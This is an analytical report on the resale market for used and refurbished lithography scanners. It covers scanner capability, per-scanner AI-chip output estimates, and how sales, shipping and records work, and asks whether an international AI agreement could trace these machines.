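# Secondhand and refurbished lithography tools: the resale market and whether it can be traced

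## Used lithography tools and why an AI agreement would need to trace them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and a scanner is the machine that does the printing. Scanners last for decades, and chipmakers often sell the ones they have outgrown. Other chipmakers, leasing firms, brokers, auction houses and the original manufacturers all deal in used scanners.

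The resale trade matters to AI policy because some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by limiting the supply of specialised AI chips. All mass production of those chips uses lithography scanners, so such an agreement depends on knowing who has the scanners, including those that have been resold.

### What a scanner does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. For each layer, the chipmaker lays down a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, exposes the film to a pattern of light, develops it and etches away the material left unprotected. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, an extract from the Dutch manufacturer's 2025 annual report, the whole process takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

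The scanner does the exposure by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto a small patch of the wafer, and the machine then moves the wafer to print the next patch. In the newest machines, the light reflects off the mask instead of passing through it. Older machines, called steppers, expose each patch in one flash, while a scanner sweeps a band of light across it. Here, "scanner" means both types unless the difference matters.

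How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how widely the optics gather light, and k1 is a factor for everything else the chipmaker can tune. Shorter wavelengths and higher numerical apertures give finer features. The industry groups its machines by the light they use, and the table lists the groups from least to most capable.

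| Family | Light source | Wavelength | Main makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | mercury lamp | 365 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| KrF | krypton fluoride laser | 248 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry ArF | argon fluoride laser | 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Immersion ArF (ArFi) | argon fluoride laser, with water between lens and wafer | 193 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| EUV | tin droplets that a laser vaporises | 13.5 nm | ASML |

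KrF and ArF machines are both called deep ultraviolet, or DUV. ASML also classes i-line machines as DUV, so a count of "DUV machines" can mix very different equipment. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report that argues for tighter export controls, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count 374 DUV machines in ASML's 2024 shipments, of which 129 were immersion tools.

The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in older types of lithography tools, but Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share at 90 percent of immersion shipments and all of EUV. They judge that no Chinese company can match ASML's machines in resolution or throughput. EUV scanners cost $150 million to $400 million each, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019.

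### Multi-patterning and overlay

A machine can print finer lines than a single exposure allows, so the ranking of families does not fully show what each can print. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, k1 cannot physically go below 0.25. The finest such lines from an immersion scanner with the widest optics on the market (a numerical aperture of 1.35) are therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm wide. The densest layers of a "7 nm" chip, which is the name of a generation and not a measurement, need lines around half that width.

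Chipmakers can get around a scanner's resolution limit with multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures. To make lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, for example, the scanner prints every other line, then uses a second mask to print the lines in between. The lines in each exposure are far enough apart for the machine to resolve, and the finished layer is twice as dense as either exposure alone.

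When a layer is printed in two exposures, the second set of lines has to line up with the first. Overlay is the accuracy, in nanometres, with which one printed pattern lines up with another. If the second set lands 4 nm off, the gaps come out at 16 nm and 24 nm instead of an even 20, and errors like that can ruin a chip. A single exposure avoids this problem within a layer because the mask fixes the spacing. Two scanners with the same light and the same lens can therefore differ greatly in value to someone who wants to make advanced chips, largely because of overlay.

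Multi-patterning adds time and expense. Fedasiuk and Torres say a modern 7 nm logic chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, of which the dozen or so most critical must run two or four times on older equipment. They report estimates that the 5 nm process under development at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that as few as 20 percent of its chips are usable. Even so, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, so an agreement that covered only EUV machines would have missed those chips.

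### Why the machines outlive their first owners

ASML's 2025 annual report states that roughly 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. The report doesn't explain how ASML arrived at this figure. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers 2023), an article on ASML's website, gave the same 95 percent, so the figure looks more like a standing estimate than a fresh count. Still, ASML services many of these machines and is better placed than anyone to know.

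Older lithography tools remain useful because most layers of most chips do not need the newest machine. Even an advanced chip uses older scanners for its coarser layers, and products such as sensors, power electronics and radio parts never need the finest ones. ASML, for example, reports that nearly all machines in its PAS 5500 family, introduced in 1991, remain in active use. It is redesigning their electronics and managing spare parts to keep them running until at least 2035. A leading chipmaker that moves to a finer process no longer needs some of its tools, but a maker of car chips may want them.

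Powers also puts the number of ASML machines at work in fabs (chip factories) at more than 5,000 at the end of 2022. Together with the 95 percent figure, that implies about 260 machines out of service. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not cover quite the same years, and it leaves out Nikon and Canon. Those 260 or so machines are in warehouses, in pieces or in scrapyards, and anyone trying to trace every scanner would have to account for them too.

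### Four things that go by the name "used"

Sellers use one word for goods that leave very different trails.

In the simplest kind of resale, the owner sells the machine as it is and the buyer takes the risk. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* contrasts this direct reselling with the company's own refurbishment, which comes with guaranteed original specifications and a full warranty. The vendor can be involved in a direct resale, since ASML lists a contact for surplus systems worldwide, but it doesn't have to be.

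Vendor-refurbished tools go back to the company that built them. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, the firm has been buying back PAS 5500s since 1997. Its factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands take them apart into modules, clean, inspect and repair the modules, then reassemble the machines and sell them with a new warranty. Early models of the later TWINSCAN line get a more standardised refurbishment, to an agreed performance level. Powers puts the total at about 30 systems in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them PAS machines, and all of them DUV as of late 2023. These tools are easier to trace than other used tools because the vendor records them a second time. However, ASML may upgrade a machine to a newer model type during refurbishment, or even convert it to a different wavelength, so it may no longer match its original record.

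Independent firms also refurbish lithography tools. Each firm sets the specification it promises to meet and finds its own parts, and the vendor may never learn of the work. The refurbished tool may work perfectly well, but the record of the refurbishment is held by a small private company, and an investigator may not find it anywhere else.

The last case is parts from a dismantled tool. Modules are sold separately because they keep other machines running, and there is no sharp line between a part and a machine. Since 2009, ASML has built every "new" PAS 5500 around a core that it bought back from an existing one. Fedasiuk and Torres see a real risk that Chinese buyers could evade controls by importing restricted components separately and assembling them at home, but they think this is much harder and slower than buying a complete machine. That seems right for a whole scanner, though it is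 less reassuring when the buyer already has an incomplete one.

### The verification problem

If states agreed to cap the production of AI chips, inspectors could count the chips leaving the handful of well-known fabs that make most of them. But the cap would hold only if nobody were making AI chips elsewhere.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes three ways to cheat. A declared fab can under-report its output or run undeclared machines, or a state can run an undeclared fab. He lists several ways to detect an undeclared fab, including satellites and other intelligence, challenge inspections of suspicious sites, and monitoring of sales by companies that supply fabs. He offers these to show that verification could work, not as a policy proposal.

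Supplier monitoring does not cover resales on the used market. Suppose ASML delivered an immersion scanner to a memory chipmaker in 2010. The chipmaker sold it to a leasing firm in 2018, the leasing firm sold it to a dealer, and a company with no public profile now owns it. ASML's sales records would list only the memory chipmaker. If the last sale took place within one country, customs would have no record of it either. An undeclared fab could acquire ten such machines over several years without placing an order that a monitor would notice.

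The obvious remedy is an inventory balance. For any country:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − scrapped tools = stock found

Resales don't change the number of lithography tools in the world, which should equal the number built minus the number scrapped. The vendors know how many they built, so if inspectors find fewer machines than this balance predicts, some are missing. The used trade makes this count less reliable in several ways. Nobody is obliged to report a scrapped tool truthfully, and Baker lists false claims of destruction among the ways to divert a machine. A rebuilt core can appear in the records as two tools, which sends inspectors looking for a machine that doesn't exist. There is also little room for error, since one percent of 5,000 machines is fifty machines, though most of those would be too old to matter.

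Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret, and that this will probably remain true for some years. They expect hidden data centres to become untraceable well before hidden fabs do. This is a fair reason not to make used scanners the top priority. It applies less to Baker's other route, in which someone hides a few extra machines inside a declared fab that makes ordinary chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that their argument weakens with time. If dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, a smaller and cruder plant will be enough. They conclude that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen controls on fabs at that point, but by then the scanners in question will already have been resold.

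### Proposals that would account for the machines

Several proposed AI agreements cover chipmaking equipment. Baker's scheme would have states report the location, specification and unique identifier of every machine that makes cutting-edge AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls for an international body to monitor the movement of critical manufacturing tools and so prevent covert production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) proposes combining fab inspections with searches of customs data for unusual movements of critical hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a documented chain of custody along the chip supply chain and fab inspections that include inventory audits.

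Other proposals rely more on restricting equipment than on keeping records of it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on access to critical equipment alongside surveillance for new fabs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs a non-proliferation agreement for AI chips with allied export controls on the machines that make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, includes lithography in its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft article with commentary from If Anyone Builds It, treats equipment more strictly than chips because a chip lasts a few years, while a production line makes chips for many years.

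Three of these eight (*Technical Requirements*, the non-proliferation proposal and the Article VI commentary) give EUV machines as their example of an input to control. EUV machines are a convenient example because one vendor makes them and few customers buy them. But SMIC made its 7 nm chips with immersion DUV scanners, and the vendor's refurbishment business has so far dealt only in DUV tools.

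To close that gap, a verification body would have to choose which models to trace, since it could not trace thousands of tools. It would have to understand how sales work, who keeps records of them, and which export rules apply to used machines. For any given scanner, it would need to identify the machine despite any upgrades and part swaps, and reconstruct its ownership history. It would then have to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a treaty.

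## Deciding which used tools need tracing

A verification body that tracked every used lithography tool would spend most of its effort on machines that could never make an AI chip. Resolution and overlay determine which machines could make one, and the number of chips each of those machines can support determines how many the body could tolerate losing track of.

### What resolution and overlay rule out

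By the Rayleigh criterion, the floor for an immersion scanner is about 36 nm, and vendors leave a small margin above it. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* gives 38 nm for ASML's NXT:1980i, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.266:

0.266 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 38 nm

A dry scanner works in air, where the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. The widest dry ArF lenses reach about 0.93, so the same k1 gives:

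0.266 × 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 55 nm

That is close to the 57 nm that Zafar reports for the XT:1450, a dry ASML model, in *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking*. The later XT:1460 has a coarser rating of 65 nm, so a newer model does not always have finer resolution.

An immersion scanner can print the densest layers of a 7 nm chip, with lines a little under 20 nm wide, by doubling the density of its pattern once. The same doubling on a dry scanner narrows its 57 nm lines to only about 28 nm, so a fab would have to split the layer further. No chipmaker is known to have sold 7 nm chips without immersion or EUV machines.

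Overlay distinguishes one immersion scanner from another. Vendors quote one figure for how well a machine lines up with its own earlier exposures and another for how well it lines up with a different machine of the same type. The second figure, matched-machine overlay, is larger and matters in any fab that sends a wafer to whichever scanner is free. It is 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980i. The newer NXT:2100i achieves 1.3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

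A vendor's overlay figure gives a rough idea of how many good chips an old immersion scanner would yield, but a poor figure does not make the machine safe to ignore. In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, which leaves two film lines for each printed one. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so the scanner's alignment matters less at that step, though it matters again when the fab cuts the lines to length and connects them to other layers. Overlay also depends on the fab's skill, and Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* describes how fabs measure the misalignment after each exposure and use the results to correct later ones. A small hidden plant could also run every critical layer through the same scanner, which would avoid the problem of matching one scanner's alignment to another's.

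### The models on the used market

The table lists models that a verification body might encounter. The chip generations are approximate, and "looser" means a matched overlay worse than the 2.5 nm of the NXT:1980 models.

| Model | Introduced | Light | Resolution | Matched overlay | Finest chip generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML PAS 5500 family | 1991 | i-line, KrF or dry ArF | 90 nm at best | looser | 90 nm |
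| ASML AT:1250 | about 2003 | dry ArF | 70 nm | looser | 65 nm |
| ASML XT:1450 | by 2009 | dry ArF | 57 nm | looser | coarser layers of advanced chips |
| ASML XT:1900i | about 2007 | immersion ArF | about 40 nm | looser | 45 to 32 nm |
| ASML NXT:1950i | about 2009 | immersion ArF | 38 nm | looser | about 20 nm |
| ASML NXT:1980Di and 1980Fi | from 2015 | immersion ArF | 38 nm | 2.5 nm | 7 nm |
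| Nikon NSR-S620D | about 2010 | immersion ArF | 38 nm | looser | about 22 nm |
| Canon FPA-6000 KrF models | early 2000s | KrF | 90 nm at best | looser | coarser layers of advanced chips |

The last column records what chipmakers have done with each machine, not the most it can do. Fabs that could buy newer scanners had no reason to push an NXT:1950i to 7 nm. Chinese fabs have already upgraded NXT:1980i machines to make 7 nm chips (summarised in OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*), so a model's original specification may understate what it can do.

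The NXT:1980 row is the most worrying because Tom's Hardware describes the NXT:1980Di as readily available secondhand. According to the same article, ASML has never built a scanner named "NXT:1980i". The press and policy reports use that name for several variants, so a tracing list would have to use the names on the machines.

Nikon's immersion scanners are less common, but they need tracing too. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years in lithography, argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's but that Nikon still cannot get them into advanced fabs. If that is right, leading chipmakers are unlikely to have Nikon machines in their plants, but a hidden fab that takes whatever it can get would not avoid them.

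A machine's model and year are poor guides to its condition. Infineon's *Wafer Fabrication Equipment*, the German chipmaker's list of surplus tools, includes an AT:1250 with only one of its two wafer stages working. Having two stages lets the machine measure one wafer while it exposes another, so this AT:1250 would run well below its rated speed until someone repaired it.

### What one immersion scanner could produce in a year

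The NXT:1980 models are the best example because they are on the used market and chipmakers have made 7 nm chips with them. The 7 nm generation is also a sensible yardstick because multi-patterning with DUV machines becomes steadily less competitive at 5 nm and below, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

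In the American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres put the ceiling for one such scanner at 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. That is 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. In practice, scanners stop for servicing, for calibration and between batches, and they run difficult layers more slowly than the rated speed. The calculation below assumes 70 percent of the ceiling, with 50 percent as a cautious alternative.

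The number of immersion passes a 7 nm wafer needs is less certain. Tom's Hardware reports up to 34 patterning steps for 7 nm with DUV machines, compared with nine with EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres count about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each, or 24 to 48 in total. The main case uses 34 passes, and the cautious case uses 60, assuming the fab also runs many of its easier layers on the immersion scanner.

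The example chip is the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI accelerator, which contains two processor dies of roughly 665 square millimetres each. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 complete dies of this size. SMIC's yield on these dies is not public, so the main case uses a yield of 40 percent. The cautious case uses 20 percent, the low estimate that Fedasiuk and Torres report for SMIC's 5 nm process.

Some accelerators also fail during packaging, when the dies and memory are combined into one unit. In *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Zafar reports an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Huawei had enough dies for a million 910Cs and could make about 750,000 from them. That suggests a packaging yield of about 75 percent.

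| Step | Main case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, passes a year | 2,400,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Passes achieved | 1,680,000 (70%) | 1,200,000 (50%) |
| Wafers finished | 49,400 (34 passes each) | 20,000 (60 passes each) |
| Dies printed, at 80 a wafer | 3,950,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Working dies | 1,580,000 (40%) | 320,000 (20%) |
| Pairs of dies | 790,000 | 160,000 |
| Accelerators after packaging (75%) | about 590,000 | about 120,000 |

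The published estimate is much closer to the cautious case. In September 2026 the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that advocates a ban on immersion exports to China, estimated that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent chips a year. *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026), an account of the report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, adds CTS's condition that the fab has enough supporting equipment. *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, repeats both.

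Neither account explains how CTS reached its number, so the reason for the gap has to be inferred. "More than 100,000" is a minimum, and the differences in yield (a factor of 2 in the table), passes per wafer (about 1.8) and running time (1.4) are enough to explain a fivefold gap. CTS may also have allowed for the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, which the same scanners can make, leaving fewer passes for processors. CTS wants a ban and had no obvious reason to pick a low number, so 100,000 is a reasonable minimum for a competent fab. A hidden plant with little experience and no vendor support would probably produce about that many or fewer.

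A comparison with the whole industry suggests that the range is plausible. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's 2026 capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month, or 720,000 a year. On the assumptions above, that would take 15 to 36 immersion scanners. Huawei's target of 1.6 million processor dies for 2026 would need between one and five, and Chinese chipmakers own several hundred, so something other than scanners must be holding Huawei back. Epoch AI, a research group, points to high-bandwidth memory, and finds that the gap in usable supply will narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. The per-scanner figure is what the lithography would allow, and a cheater would still have to obtain the memory and all the other equipment.

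### How many missing scanners would matter

Accelerators differ in speed, so an agreement would probably count computing power in a common unit. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100 chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. At that ratio, one diverted scanner would support production of at least 60,000 H100-equivalents a year using the CTS figure, and about 350,000 in the main case.

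In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with a co-author of the CTS report, co-host Aqib Zakaria puts the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China at around one million H100-equivalents in October 2026, and the US total at upwards of thirty million. He calls these numbers hazy. Suppose an agreement froze both stocks and its parties accepted hidden production of 1 percent of the US total, or 300,000 H100-equivalents a year. Five diverted scanners would use up that allowance at the CTS rate, and one would in the main case.

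An agreement that let production keep growing could tolerate losing far more scanners. Nick Brown, the CTS co-author, says in the same interview that China's whole stock of immersion scanners, devoted entirely to AI chips, could produce about a tenth of US output through 2035. On that estimate, it would take about thirty of the roughly 340 machines to reach 1 percent of US output. How many scanners an agreement can tolerate losing therefore depends heavily on its terms. It also depends on how long they stay hidden, since a diverted scanner keeps working until someone finds it. Even at the lower rate, two scanners hidden for three years would produce 360,000 H100-equivalents.

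Under the strict kind of agreement, the verification body would need to notice the loss of about five machines, and preferably of one. A statistical estimate of the inventory balance would not be precise enough, so the body would have to account for the machines one by one. ASML's immersion scanners in service probably number between 1,000 and 2,000. If they made up a third of the more than 5,000 machines at work in 2022, as they did of DUV shipments in 2024, there were about 1,700 then. The real number was probably lower, because the oldest machines are all dry, but ASML shipped another 260 immersion scanners in 2024 and 2025. A 1 percent error in a count of 1,500 would be fifteen scanners, three times the allowed loss.

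### Where to draw the line

Tracing only immersion scanners would cover one or two thousand ASML machines and perhaps a couple of hundred from Nikon, judging by Nikon's share of recent shipments. These include every DUV machine known to have printed the critical layers of a 7 nm chip. The risk is that someone might use untraced dry machines with heavy multi-patterning instead, but that risk is small as long as frontier AI chips need something like a 7 nm process.

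Tracing could be limited to the immersion models with the best overlay, as some export rules are. This would save little work and leave out the XT:1900i and NXT:1950i, which have nearly the same resolution as the NXT:1980 models and whose overlay an owner may be able to improve. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a tool uses water under the lens than to check an overlay figure.

**All ArF machines.** The argument for including dry machines is that no fab makes a 7 nm wafer with immersion scanners alone. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* describes how dry ArF and KrF machines usually print the less demanding features. The operators of a hidden fab would want those machines too, and buying several at once could reveal the fab.

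The weakness of this argument is that the fab could do without dry tools, because an immersion scanner can print coarse patterns as well as fine ones. If one machine had to run all 80 or so lithography steps of a 7 nm wafer, its output would fall from 120,000 accelerators a year to 90,000 in the cautious case, and from 590,000 to about 250,000 in the main case. Some coarse layers use thick films designed for longer wavelengths, so the fab would also have to rework part of its process. Even so, losing access to dry tools would only slow a cheater, not stop it. Purchases of dry tools are also poor evidence of cheating, since makers of sensors and car chips buy the same machines for ordinary reasons.

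Tracing all DUV machines would cover most of the 5,000 or more ASML machines, the KrF and i-line tools of Nikon and Canon, and almost all of ASML's refurbishment business. The benefit would be small, because these machines are the easiest to replace and finding one would reveal the least.

The best choice is to trace every immersion scanner, whatever its age or vendor, and to record dry ArF machines only where an inspector already has a reason to look. The parties should review this rule if dangerous AI comes to run on simpler chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten think it might. A fab with only dry machines could then pose a risk, and it would be hard to recover records of the dry machines sold in the meantime. An easy compromise would be to require owners of dry ArF machines to keep their sale documents, without anyone checking them for now.

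None of these options covers scanners built by new vendors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* describes a Chinese-designed immersion scanner that SMIC has been testing since September 2025, which the Financial Times compared to the NXT:1950i. If such machines reach volume production, a list that starts from the records of ASML, Nikon and Canon would omit them, so the inspectors would also need the new vendors' records.

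## How a used scanner is sold, moved and restarted

If a verification body has to account for each immersion scanner, it needs to know what happens to a scanner between its first fab and its next. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1950Hi*, a listing on an online marketplace for used chipmaking equipment, describes an immersion scanner with 38 nm resolution that entered service in September 2010. According to the listing, the machine is still running, so the process of moving it has not begun.

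The table shows the steps. Sellers, movers and vendors seldom publish their schedules or fees, so the durations are rough estimates for an immersion scanner, and the cost column shows who usually pays rather than how much.

| Step | Who acts | Rough duration | Who usually pays | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to sell | First owner | Months | First owner | Asset register, internal approval |
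| Valuation and listing | Owner, broker or marketplace | Weeks to months | Seller, often through a commission | Specification sheet, photographs |
| Inspection | Buyer's engineers | Days | Buyer | Inspection report, test data |
| Contract | Buyer and seller, sometimes a lender | Weeks | Each side pays its own costs | Contract, invoice, bank transfer |
| Deinstallation and crating | Vendor's engineers or specialist movers | Weeks | Whoever the contract names | Decontamination certificate, packing list |
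| Freight and customs | Freight forwarder, customs broker | Days by air, weeks by sea | Whoever the contract names | Waybill, insurance policy, customs declaration |
| Reinstallation | Vendor's or independent engineers | Weeks | Buyer | Installation log, service contract |
| Requalification | Buyer's engineers and the installers | Weeks to months | Buyer | Acceptance test results |

Private companies hold nearly all of these records. Only the customs declaration, filed when a machine crosses a border, routinely goes to a government.

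### Why and when the first owner sells

A leading chipmaker typically uses a new scanner for 10 to 15 years, according to ASML's history of the PAS 5500. The machine starts on the most demanding layers of a chip and moves to easier ones as newer scanners arrive. Eventually the owner needs the floor space more than the machine, or changes its whole production line. Micron, the American memory maker, sold its equipment for 200 mm wafers over several years after the industry began moving to 300 mm wafers in 2000.

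Used scanners can reach the market in groups because a change of production line affects many tools at once. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1700Fi* is one of three listings for the same immersion model, with consecutive product numbers and nearly identical descriptions, so one owner probably offered all three together. A sale of three machines matters for an agreement that can tolerate losing only about five.

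The owner's records are the best starting point for tracing a machine, but they can have gaps. Infineon's surplus site lists an ion implanter, a machine that embeds charged atoms in the wafer, with its serial number, inventory number and location down to the floor of a fab in Kulim, Malaysia. The entry gives the tool's origin as "IR Singapore", probably a plant of International Rectifier, which Infineon bought in 2015, but it omits the date of first use. If a large chipmaker doesn't know when a tool was first used, a small dealer that later resells it is unlikely to know either.

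### Who handles the sale

Some chipmakers sell their surplus equipment directly. Infineon sells through its own website, and Intel through Intel Resale Corporation. These sales are the simplest case for an investigator, because the seller is a well-known company that also used the machine.

Leasing and finance companies are a common alternative. Sumitomo Mitsui Finance and Leasing, Mitsubishi HC Capital and Macquarie's semiconductor business all deal in used tools. A lease separates the owner from the user, so a scanner can change owners without moving, or move to another fab without changing owners. Sales records alone would miss the second case.

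Finance companies also resell machines on behalf of their owners. One of the PAS 5500 scanners that Micron bought in the 1990s went to its second owner through an investment bank that offered leasing and resale services to chipmakers. ASML later refurbished the machine, upgraded it to a newer model and sold it to a technology company that makes chips for virtual reality. By 2021, the scanner was about 25 years old and on its third owner. ASML describes its history as typical.

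Brokers match buyers with sellers, while dealers buy tools and hold them in stock. The South Korean company SurplusGLOBAL is among the largest, and others include CSI SEMI and CAE Online. Many firms do both, so an outsider often can't tell whether the company advertising a scanner owns it, has it on consignment or has only heard that it is for sale.

Marketplaces put many sellers on one site. *The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Saénz, 2024) describes Moov as a platform based in Arizona and Texas that also manages the transaction and delivery. Because Moov offers insurance, logistics and refurbishment, it probably has fuller records of each completed sale than a directory such as 4Semi, which only advertises what is available.

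Auction houses sell tools from closed fabs and bankrupt owners, usually as is and with a deadline for the buyer to remove them. There may be little time to inspect a machine or vet a bidder. EquipNet, a surplus-equipment firm, runs both auctions and ordinary sales.

Vendors also buy machines back. According to Powers, ASML has a refurbishment site in the United States as well as its factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands. A scanner that goes through the vendor may therefore cross one border on its way to the workshop and another on its way to its new owner.

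### What the seller discloses

Sellers price a used scanner by both its model and its condition. Listings for several ASML scanners show how much the details vary.

| Model | Type | Year | Status | Details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT:1250 | Dry ArF | Not given | One of two wafer stages works | Buyer may inspect in person or by video |
| XT:1400E | Dry ArF | 2005 | Dismantled | Acceptance test document, software release |
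| XT:1400F | Dry ArF | Unknown | Dismantled | Hard disk missing |
| XT:1700Fi (three machines) | Immersion | 2008 to 2009 | Unknown | Laser condition, lens measurements |
| XT:1950Hi | Immersion | 2010 | Running | Full configuration, hard disk included |

The AT:1250 comes from Infineon's site and the rest from Moov. Moov lists the XT:1400E with a valid "ATP-document", most likely the record of an acceptance test, the measurements that show a scanner meets its specification. Moov's XT:1400F has no hard disk. A scanner's disk holds software and settings specific to that machine, so the buyer will need to find replacements before the scanner can run.

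Buyers also look for worn parts. The three XT:1700Fi scanners are more than 15 years old, but their lasers have between 90.5 and 98.3 percent of their life remaining, which suggests that someone has replaced the lasers' main parts.

The most detailed listing is for the XT:1950Hi, which has an overlay of 4 nm on a single machine and 7 nm between matched machines. The matched figure for the newer NXT:1980i is 2.5 nm. The XT:1950Hi can process 148 wafers an hour, a little over half the NXT:1980i's rate.

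Even this listing does not identify the machine. It gives the laser model, lens type and power supply, but no serial number, location or owner. The product number, 112220, is Moov's own, and ASML would not recognize it. Some image file names contain the date 30 August 2024, which may be when the pictures were prepared.

### What a used scanner costs

Prices of used scanners are mostly private. The listings for the XT:1950Hi and the AT:1250 show no price, and buyers have to ask for a quote. There appears to be no public price series for used KrF, dry ArF or immersion scanners, so outsiders can't tell what a typical machine of each type sells for or how its price has changed.

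Prices for parts are easier to find. *SemiconductorSpares* offers a fiber optic light source from a dry ArF scanner for $2,109.20 with a 90-day warranty, listed as *ASML 4022.480.66105 Fiber Optic Light Source TWINSCAN XT:1250 System Working*. This price can't be used to estimate the cost of a complete machine.

What a buyer pays for a scanner also depends on how soon it can start work. A running machine lets the buyer test it before paying, whereas a machine in crates might need expensive repairs that nobody can see. Time matters too. At its rated speed, the XT:1950Hi exposes about 25,000 wafers a week:

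148 × 24 × 7 ≈ 24,900

The owner therefore loses up to that many exposures for each week the scanner sits in a crate. A chipmaker that can tolerate only a short gap in production will pay more for a machine that is ready to install, while one that can wait can save money by accepting a machine that needs work.

### Inspection and contract

The buyer's engineers check that the machine matches its description, measure its resolution, focus, overlay and speed, and look through the service history for repeated faults. They can do much less if the tool is no longer connected. For example, Infineon lets buyers inspect one of its implanters on site, but without power, so they can't run it.

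Infineon asks its staff, among other things, whether a surplus tool is complete or only good for parts, whether it has been upgraded or refurbished, whether it broke down badly in the last three years and which chemicals have contaminated it. The answers would help an inspector because they record the tool's condition when it is sold. However, these are one company's questions, and no rule requires other sellers to ask them.

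The contract settles who owns the machine at each stage of the move and who pays if something breaks. It usually lists the model, serial number and accessories, and may require the seller to keep the scanner running until a final test. Buyers often pay a deposit before dismantling begins and the balance after shipment or acceptance. An intermediary that doesn't want the two sides to deal directly may sign one contract with the seller and another with the buyer, so neither contract shows the whole sale.

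### Taking it apart and shipping it

Before shutting down the scanner, engineers measure its performance so the buyer can compare the results with those after installation. They also back up its software and settings. An immersion scanner then needs draining and drying, since water left under the lens could damage it. The laser gases, which include toxic fluorine, must be removed safely. Specialists clean the machine and certify that it is safe to handle.

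Engineers lock the moving stages in place and separate the machine into modules. They wrap each module to keep out dust and pack it in a crate that limits shocks and temperature changes. Sensors inside the crates record rough handling. The packing list should give the contents of each crate and the serial numbers of the main modules. These details make the list one of the most useful records of a resale, especially if some modules later go to a different destination.

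Infineon planned to dismantle a 150 mm wafer-cleaning machine, a much simpler tool than a scanner, in May 2026 and have it ready for the buyer in July. A scanner is unlikely to take less time, because it has more modules and more delicate optics. A tool can also wait a long time for a buyer before it is dismantled. Infineon lists its *ASML-AT1250 DUV193nm* beside a machine that coats and develops wafers, and the coating and developing machine last worked in production on 5 May 2025.

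A freight forwarder books trucks and aircraft or ships, and a customs broker files the export and import declarations. The international customs code for chipmaking machines, 8486.20, does not separate new tools from used ones or scanners from most other equipment, though some countries add their own digits to distinguish lithography tools. The declaration identifies an exporter and an importer, but either could be a dealer or a forwarder instead of a fab. Its accuracy also depends on the exporter describing the machine correctly.

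If a dealer has bought the scanner for stock, it goes to a warehouse. Nothing requires the dealer to install the scanner or to say when it will be sold. A scanner is least visible to monitors while it is in storage, because it is not printing wafers, drawing power or being serviced by the vendor.

### Starting it again

The new fab must prepare a clean room, a floor that does not vibrate, and supplies of power, purified air and, for an immersion machine, very pure water. The XT:1950Hi comes with its own 135 kVA power unit and air filters. Buyers who wait until the crates arrive to start this work can lose months.

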